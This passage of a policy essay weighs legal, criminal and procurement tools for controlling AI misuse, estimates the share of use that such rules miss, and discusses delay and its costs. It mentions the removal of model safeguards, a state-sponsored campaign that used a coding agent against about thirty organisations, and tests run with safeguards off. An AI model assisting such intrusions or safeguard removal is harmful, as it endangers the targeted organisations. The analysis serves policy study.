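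The Court added an exception in *MGM v. Grokster* (2005). Grokster and StreamCast gave away file-sharing programs that people used overwhelmingly for piracy. Unlike Napster, the programs had no central index the companies could filter. The justices held unanimously that a company is liable if it distributes a tool with the aim of promoting infringement. They pointed to the companies' efforts to win over Napster's former users, their failure to develop filters, and advertising income that grew with use. By analogy, someone who advertises an altered model as good for writing ransomware would face a much greater risk of liability than the developer of an ordinary model that criminals happen to use.

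Grokster closed that year, and its successor LimeWire shut down after losing in court in 2010. The research firm NPD found that the share of American internet users who got music from file-sharing networks fell from 16% in late 2007 to 9% in late 2010. Some of that fall came before LimeWire closed, when legal services were already improving. BitTorrent survived because it is an open method of moving files that has many lawful uses and doesn't need a company to offer it.

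The American record industry's campaign of suing users ran from 2003 to 2008. It took action against about 35,000 people, most of whom settled for a few thousand dollars. Surveys by the Pew Research Center found that the share of internet users who said they downloaded music fell from 29% to 14% within months of the first suits, though some people had probably just stopped admitting it. By early 2005 the share was back to 22%. Juries awarded enormous sums against the few who fought, including $675,000 against a student over 30 songs, and these awards made the industry very unpopular.

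The attempt to make carriers pay for their customers' copyright infringement ended in March 2026, when the Supreme Court decided *Cox v. Sony Music*. Record companies had sued Cox, an internet provider, in 2018, and a jury awarded them $1 billion. Cox had received more than 160,000 notices of infringement by its customers over about two years. It had disconnected only 32 customers for infringement and hundreds of thousands for not paying their bills. The Court held that a provider is liable only if it intended the infringement, either by encouraging it or by offering a service tailored to it, and that knowing about it is not enough. Two of the nine justices agreed that Cox should win but thought this rule too narrow.

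A cloud company that rented chips to a criminal could make the same argument as Cox. The decision interprets copyright law, so a legislature could still give AI hosts a stricter duty, but it shouldn't expect judges to create one. It would have to specify what a host must do after a warning. In September, senators discussed a similar "duty of care" for developers, under which the commerce secretary could ask for proof of reasonable precautions, according to Reuters' *US Senators Mull Pact Requiring AI Giants to Prevent Catastrophic Risks* (2026).

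### Criminal penalties

Liability is a weaker deterrent for firms and individuals who can't pay damages. Criminal law partly fills this gap, because prison can deter people who have no money to lose. The clearest example for AI is Britain's Crime and Policing Act, which became law in April 2026. The Act makes it an offence to make, adapt, possess, supply or offer to supply an AI tool designed to produce images of child sexual abuse, with a maximum sentence of five years. Ministers decide when many of the Act's provisions take effect.

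The offence covers only tools made or adapted for this purpose, so a general image model falls outside it even if a criminal could misuse it. This narrow scope makes a ban on possession tolerable, because almost nobody has a lawful reason to own such a tool. Millions of people, however, have lawful reasons to own models that would fail an alignment test.

Even this narrow law made developers and child-protection groups reluctant to test whether ordinary models can produce abuse images, because the tests themselves could create illegal images. In November 2025 the government proposed an amendment to let authorised testers run these checks. A law that criminalises a dangerous ability needs a similar exemption from the start.

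Since 2008 Britain's computer misuse law has punished people who make or supply hacking tools intending them for crime, or who supply them believing they will probably be used for it. The law deals with tools that also have legitimate uses by considering what the supplier intends or believes. A comparable offence could cover someone who removes a model's safeguards and offers the result to fraudsters. Police would rarely detect private possession, but they often find files when they search a suspect's computer for another reason, and the offence would let prosecutors act before the suspect had used the model.

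### Governments as customers

A government can also refuse to buy models that fail its standard. This requires no power over anyone else, and the government can change the terms with each contract. The American government already does this for one aspect of model behaviour. An executive order of July 2025 required agencies to buy only language models that were "truth-seeking" and ideologically neutral, and guidance issued that December directed them to put the requirement into contracts.

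Government purchasing can change a whole market when compliance is cheap and manufacturers prefer to sell one version to everybody. In 1993 President Clinton ordered federal agencies to buy computers that met the Energy Star standard for saving power. Manufacturers could meet it at little cost, and within a few years most new computers and monitors did. But federal purchases of the Clipper chip did not create a private market for it.

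AI developers can also make a separate version for the government. In June 2025 Anthropic announced models for national security customers that refuse less often when they handle classified material. An agency may also want something that conflicts with a developer's safeguards. In early 2026 the Defense Department pressed Anthropic to drop its bans on using Claude for mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. The company refused, President Trump told agencies to stop using its products, and Anthropic sued. A purchasing rule for aligned models therefore needs a published standard for alignment, or each department will define it to suit its own work.

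Banning software from government devices has had little visible effect on private use. Congress banned TikTok from federal devices in December 2022, but the company's reported number of American users rose from 150 million in March 2023 to 170 million a year later. Australia, Taiwan and several American states barred DeepSeek from official devices in early 2025, but American companies were making substantial use of Chinese models by 2026. The bans may still be justified because they protect official data.

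Purchasing rules have a better chance of working if they also cover what contractors use outside their government work. A 2018 law bars American agencies from signing contracts with companies that use certain equipment from Huawei and other Chinese firms, even in work unrelated to the government. The Labor Department has long estimated that federal contractors employ about a fifth of American workers, so a similar rule for AI models would bind many companies that never sell software to the government. Some small suppliers would probably give up federal work rather than trace every model inside the programs they use.

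## Estimating how much use a rule would miss

A purchasing rule binds contractors, a licence binds developers and a chip rule binds data centres. A drafter who combines such measures needs a way to add up what still escapes them all. One way is to divide all use of AI models into routes, meaning the ways people get access to a model. Missed use is then

*M* = Σ *s*<sub>*i*</sub> × (1 − *c*<sub>*i*</sub>)

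where *s*<sub>*i*</sub> is route *i*'s share of all use and *c*<sub>*i*</sub> is the share of use on that route that complies with the rule. The figures in this example are illustrative.

| Route | Share of use | Compliance | Missed use, as a share of all use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hosted models | 80% | 99% | 0.8% |
| Open weights on commercial clouds | 15% | 90% | 1.5% |
| Private hardware | 5% | 20% | 4.0% |
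| Total | 100% | | 6.3% |

Nearly two thirds of the missed use comes from private hardware, even though that route accounts for the smallest share of all use. If the providers of hosted models complied perfectly, total missed use would still be 5.5%. To halve the original total by acting on private hardware alone, the authorities would have to raise compliance there from 20% to 83%, which they could hardly do without inspecting people's computers.

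### How large the routes are

Nobody publishes a count of all use, and the partial counts disagree. *State of AI* (Aubakirova, Atallah and colleagues, 2025) reports that open-weight models handled about a third of all tokens on OpenRouter by late 2025. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) reports that eight of OpenRouter's ten most-used models were open-weight by August 2026. But Borri, Liu and Tsyvinski estimate in *The Cross-Section of Stock Returns and AI Exposure* (2026) that OpenRouter carries only about 2% of the world's tokens, and they think developers and sophisticated users are overrepresented there.

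The answer also depends on whether we count tokens, spending or developers. Vercel, a company that hosts websites, runs a similar service for business applications. In June 2026, open-weight models processed 29% of the service's tokens but accounted for less than 4% of spending, according to Vercel's *AI Gateway Production Index* (2026). By August, their shares had risen to 56% of tokens and 14% of spending, according to Kitson's *Open weight models process majority of AI tokens for the first time* (2026). In Mozilla's survey of developers, 79% used open models, 71% used closed ones, and half used both.

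Commercial clouds may well have more than the 15% in the example. Lambert (2026), in *How big is the open model economy today?*, calls all measurements of open-model use "incredibly imprecise", partly because Amazon and Microsoft don't seem to publish a breakdown. But one hosting company, Fireworks, announced in November that it was processing more than 40 trillion tokens a day on models customised for its customers, or more than 280 trillion a week. OpenRouter handled 210 trillion in the week to 22 November, according to Yicai Global's *Chinese LLMs Rank First in Call Volume on OpenRouter*.

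If commercial clouds accounted for 50% of use and hosted models for 45%, and compliance stayed the same, the rule would miss about 9.5% of use, more than half of it on the clouds. This would be less of a problem for a regulator than it looks, because cloud companies are much easier to supervise than laptops.

Private hardware is the hardest route to measure. Epoch AI calculates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle owned 71% of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025. Private owners can have had only part of the other 29%, because rival AI developers and smaller cloud companies also owned some of it. But this doesn't usefully limit estimates of how much people use small models, which can run on a laptop.

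For *Ollama in the Wild*, Xu, Li and colleagues (2026) scanned the internet daily for a year to find publicly accessible computers running Ollama. On the last day, in February 2026, they found 16,059. Of the addresses whose names suggested who operated them, 57% belonged to cloud and hosting companies and 15% to home connections. Much of what looks like private use therefore runs on rented machines, and a government can regulate the companies that rent them out. The scan missed most home use, though, because a normal installation of Ollama accepts requests only from the computer it is on.

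The same study gives some evidence about compliance. Xu and colleagues followed servers with five known security flaws and found that operators had upgraded between 0.43% and 2.9% of them by the end. Many of the servers had disappeared by then, but operators had upgraded at most about 8% of those that remained. These operators neglected a free update that protected their own machines, so few of them would probably install one that a regulator wanted. However, the model the researchers saw most often had only 135 million parameters, and a sensible rule would exempt such a weak model.

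Models with their safeguards removed are easy to find. *Uncensored Open-weight Models* (2026) counted 12,360 Hugging Face repositories connected with removing safeguards. Two thirds were compressed copies, the kind people run at home. The paper also found 1,643 applications on GitHub that used or recommended such models. The Hugging Face repositories are less than 1% of what the site hosts, but nobody knows what share of private use they account for, so the 20% compliance in the example is a guess.

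### When stricter checks push people elsewhere

The formula holds each route's share of use fixed, but people can change routes. Suppose a government makes cloud companies check models more strictly, which raises compliance on commercial clouds from 90% to 99%. If nobody moved, missed use would fall from 6.3% to about 5%. But if the checks pushed a third of cloud use onto private hardware, each of those two routes would have 10% of all use, and missed use would rise to 8.9%. The stricter checks would increase missed use if more than about 11% of cloud use moved.

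This estimate assumes that people who move comply as rarely as those already using private hardware. But a hospital that moved an approved model to its own servers to avoid paperwork would still be complying. The rule would miss 4.9% of use if everyone who moved kept complying, and 9.9% if they all moved to run forbidden models. A drafter therefore needs to know why people would move as well as how many would.

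The evidence on how much use a rule would miss is weak. Gomes cites a 2025 survey by the research firm Gartner in which 69% of 302 cybersecurity leaders suspected, or had evidence, that their employees were using forbidden AI tools. The survey counted organisations, not employees, so one employee breaking the rule is enough to put an organisation in the 69%. In companies with 1,000 staff, that figure could result from only about one employee in 850 breaking the rule. The tools were also public and probably mostly hosted by providers, so a national rule on providers would still have covered much of this use.

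*Where there's a will there's a way* (2024) compared scientists' use of ChatGPT in countries with and without access to it. In a sample of 15,299 papers, estimated use was 2.2 percentage points higher in the countries without access. In a smaller "clean" sample of 2,220 papers, it was 2.1 points lower, a difference that could easily be chance. Scientists in the countries without access may also have needed more help with English. The study is decent evidence that blocking a service by country doesn't stop determined professionals, but these scientists were still using the same hosted model, not switching to an unsupervised one.

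The effect of suspending Claude Fable 5 in June 2026 is hard to isolate because users had other reasons to switch to open models. Four days after the suspension order, Gordon (2026) suggested in *Anthropic’s Fable fiasco leaves the door open for open-source AI* that it could greatly increase the use of open models, including Chinese ones. The open-weight share of Vercel's tokens rose from 11% in April to 29% in June and 56% in August. But GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3 also came out that summer, and the August figures imply that a token from an open model cost about an eighth as much as one from a closed model. That price difference could explain the change without the order.

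Price also affects which model people choose. Kitson reports that nine in ten teams on Vercel that had been using Fable 5 cut back on it in August, and that more of them switched to Anthropic's Opus 5, which costs about half as much per token, than to any other model. An approved model that is cheap and good enough would probably keep many users from leaving. Gomes likewise expects monitored clouds with subsidised access to retain more use than restriction alone would, but not to retain the people who want to avoid supervision.

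None of these sources measures the share of cloud use that would move to private hardware under stricter checks, which the formula needs. A government could find out by introducing the checks at some cloud companies before others and comparing how much business each group lost, although some customers would switch to a competitor instead.

### Harms from total use and harms from one user

Some harms grow roughly in line with total use, such as bad medical advice, encouragement of delusions and agents that delete customers' files. For these, a rule with 94% compliance is a success unless the people who evade it each cause far more harm, as the owners of altered diesel pickups did.

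Other harms need only one capable person. Suppose 100 people have the skill and the intention to cause a disaster with a forbidden model, and each has a 5% chance of escaping the rule. The chance that at least one escapes is

1 − 0.95<sup>100</sup> ≈ 99.4%.

To bring this below 10%, the rule would have to reduce each person's chance of escaping to about one in a thousand. No measure on private hardware seems likely to achieve that.

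The calculation assumes that the 100 attempts are independent, so one person's success doesn't change anyone else's chances. People assume this because it keeps the arithmetic simple and nobody has data on how the attempts are connected. But many attempts would depend on the same leaked file or the same tool for removing safeguards. In the extreme case, where either all 100 escape or none do, the chance of any escape is only 5%, but all 100 then get the model at once. The expected number of escapes is still five, the same as if the attempts were independent. Connections can also raise each person's chance above 5%, because the first person to succeed can publish the method.

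Someone who escapes the rule still needs materials, money and luck to cause a disaster, so the chance of a disaster is lower than the 99.4% chance that someone escapes. Suppose each person with the model has a 1% chance of causing a disaster. If there were no rule and all 100 people had the model, the chance of at least one disaster would be about 63%. With the rule, each person's chance of both escaping it and causing a disaster is 0.05%, and the chance of at least one disaster falls to about 5%. A rule that someone will almost certainly escape can still prevent most of the danger, though whether a 5% chance is acceptable depends on how bad the disaster would be.

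Escapes can happen on hosted models as well. In September 2025 Anthropic detected a campaign, which it attributed to a Chinese state-sponsored group, that used its coding agent to attack about thirty organisations. Woodward and Rogoyski (2026), in *Sovereign by necessity?*, report that the model did an estimated 80% to 90% of the tactical work and that a small number of the intrusions succeeded. Anthropic could detect the campaign because the model ran on a supervised service. If the group had used a downloaded model on its own machines, no provider could have noticed.

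### What delay is worth

A control on a new ability may last only until open-weight models catch up, which takes about four to seven months for cyberattacks. How much this delay is worth depends on what defenders do with it. Suppose they need *p* months to protect themselves against the new ability, attackers who have it cause harm of *h* a month until then, and the control keeps it from attackers for *d* months. If defenders start work at once, the control prevents harm of

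*h* × min(*d*, *p*).

With *h* at $100 million, *p* at nine months and *d* at six, attackers have three months instead of nine, and the control prevents $600 million of harm. If defenders wait to start until attackers have the ability, they still need nine months, and the control only delays the same harm by six months.

The delay was keeping important abilities from attackers in the summer of 2026. Woodward and Rogoyski summarise the British and American tests of Kimi K3, which included 41 recent flaws in a browser component. K3 never ran code of its choice on the target, while the best closed models did so for an average of twenty flaws. On a simulated company network, K3 completed the whole attack in one attempt out of ten, against six or seven for the strongest closed models. The testers had switched off the closed models' safeguards, so an ordinary customer would have found those models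 less useful for attacks.

Defenders have already used AI successfully. In July 2025 Google's Big Sleep agent found a critical flaw in SQLite, a widely used database program, that only attackers had known about, in time for it to be fixed before they could exploit it. A two-year competition run by DARPA, the US military's research agency, produced systems that find and repair flaws in real open-source software without human help. IBM found that breaches cost organisations over $2 million less on average if they used AI and automation extensively for security. Those organisations may also be better run in other ways, so AI may not explain the whole difference.

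After a flaw is found, somebody still has to install the fix. The neglected Ollama servers suggest that some computers would be no safer after six months than after one day. Clem Delangue, the head of Hugging Face, says a system that stops one attack can stop millions more, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*. Papadatos, a critic of releasing dangerous abilities openly, calls this overstated and argues that a ransomware gang can change its tactics in a week while a hospital cannot. Delangue's point applies best to large companies that update their software automatically, while Papadatos's objection fits everyone else better.

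Defenders also need the new models during the delay. The June order took Fable 5 and Mythos 5 away from security teams in allied countries as well as from possible attackers, so those teams lost some of the time the control was supposed to give them. A better rule would give vetted defenders early access, as Anthropic had done with Mythos 5.

Some sceptics would focus on defence instead. *You Can't Export-Control the Future*, from ICLE, an American law and economics centre, compares AI to malware, which is hard to contain and does most damage where people use it. It recommends concentrating on cloud services, identity checks and monitoring, and encouraging open-source tools for defenders. This is good advice under any rule, but only some form of control can give defenders a new ability before attackers get it.

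### What control costs

A rule's benefits have to be weighed against drawbacks that an estimate of missed use doesn't include, such as lost research. *Who Uses Open-Weight Models?* (2026) examined research papers on language models and found that in papers using several model families, 59.3% of the models chosen were open-weight. Such papers often compare many models, so the figure overstates how much researchers depend on open-weight ones. In papers that used a single family, Alibaba's Qwen alone accounted for 22%.

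Scientists have good reasons to prefer open models. *How Open Must Language Models be to Enable Reliable Scientific Inference?* (2026) describes a closed model as a hidden procedure that may combine several models with filters on their inputs and outputs. If its answers change, a researcher can't tell which part caused the change. AISI notes that some safety research, including its own, requires access to weights. A rule that ended open releases could therefore slow alignment research. An exemption for research would reduce the delay, but the exempt copies could leak, as Llama did.

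Control also concentrates power in large companies and governments. Anthropic already received 64% of the money spent through Vercel's service in August, Kitson reports, and a rule that only large companies could afford to satisfy would protect such a position. ICLE complains that the debate confuses national security with the protection of established companies. Woodward and Rogoyski apply to AI the political scientists Henry Farrell and Abraham Newman's idea that a state controlling the hub of a network can cut others off or watch what passes through it. A host that can check for misuse can also read business plans and private conversations, and its government may demand them. Extending such checks to private hardware, where most of the missed use in the example occurs, would put people who have done nothing wrong under surveillance.

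Poorer countries would lose more than rich ones, because most of them have no domestic alternative. Gomes cites research that found public cloud regions in only 39 countries, of which 30 offered the chips used for AI. With open weights, a country without such data centres can adapt a small model to its own language and run it on ordinary servers. Mozilla describes farmers in East Africa who diagnose diseased cassava plants with a model that runs offline on a phone. Exempting models that small would add little risk, because they can't do much harm yet.

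Governments that can't rely on access look for other suppliers. Just Security's *Amid the Open-Source AI Debate, America Needs a New Theory* reports that Chinese models made up 41% of downloads from Hugging Face over a year, and argues that restricting American open releases would send more users to them. After the June order, the French president warned that European governments couldn't build on models that might be switched off overnight. Woodward and Rogoyski compare this with satellite navigation. The United States kept the ability to deny GPS to others in a crisis, and Europe, Russia and China spent tens of billions of dollars on their own systems, even though Europe had been an American ally for decades. Woodward and Rogoyski recommend that smaller countries negotiate guaranteed access, but the European case suggests that a guarantee won't reassure everyone if the government giving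 it can withdraw it.
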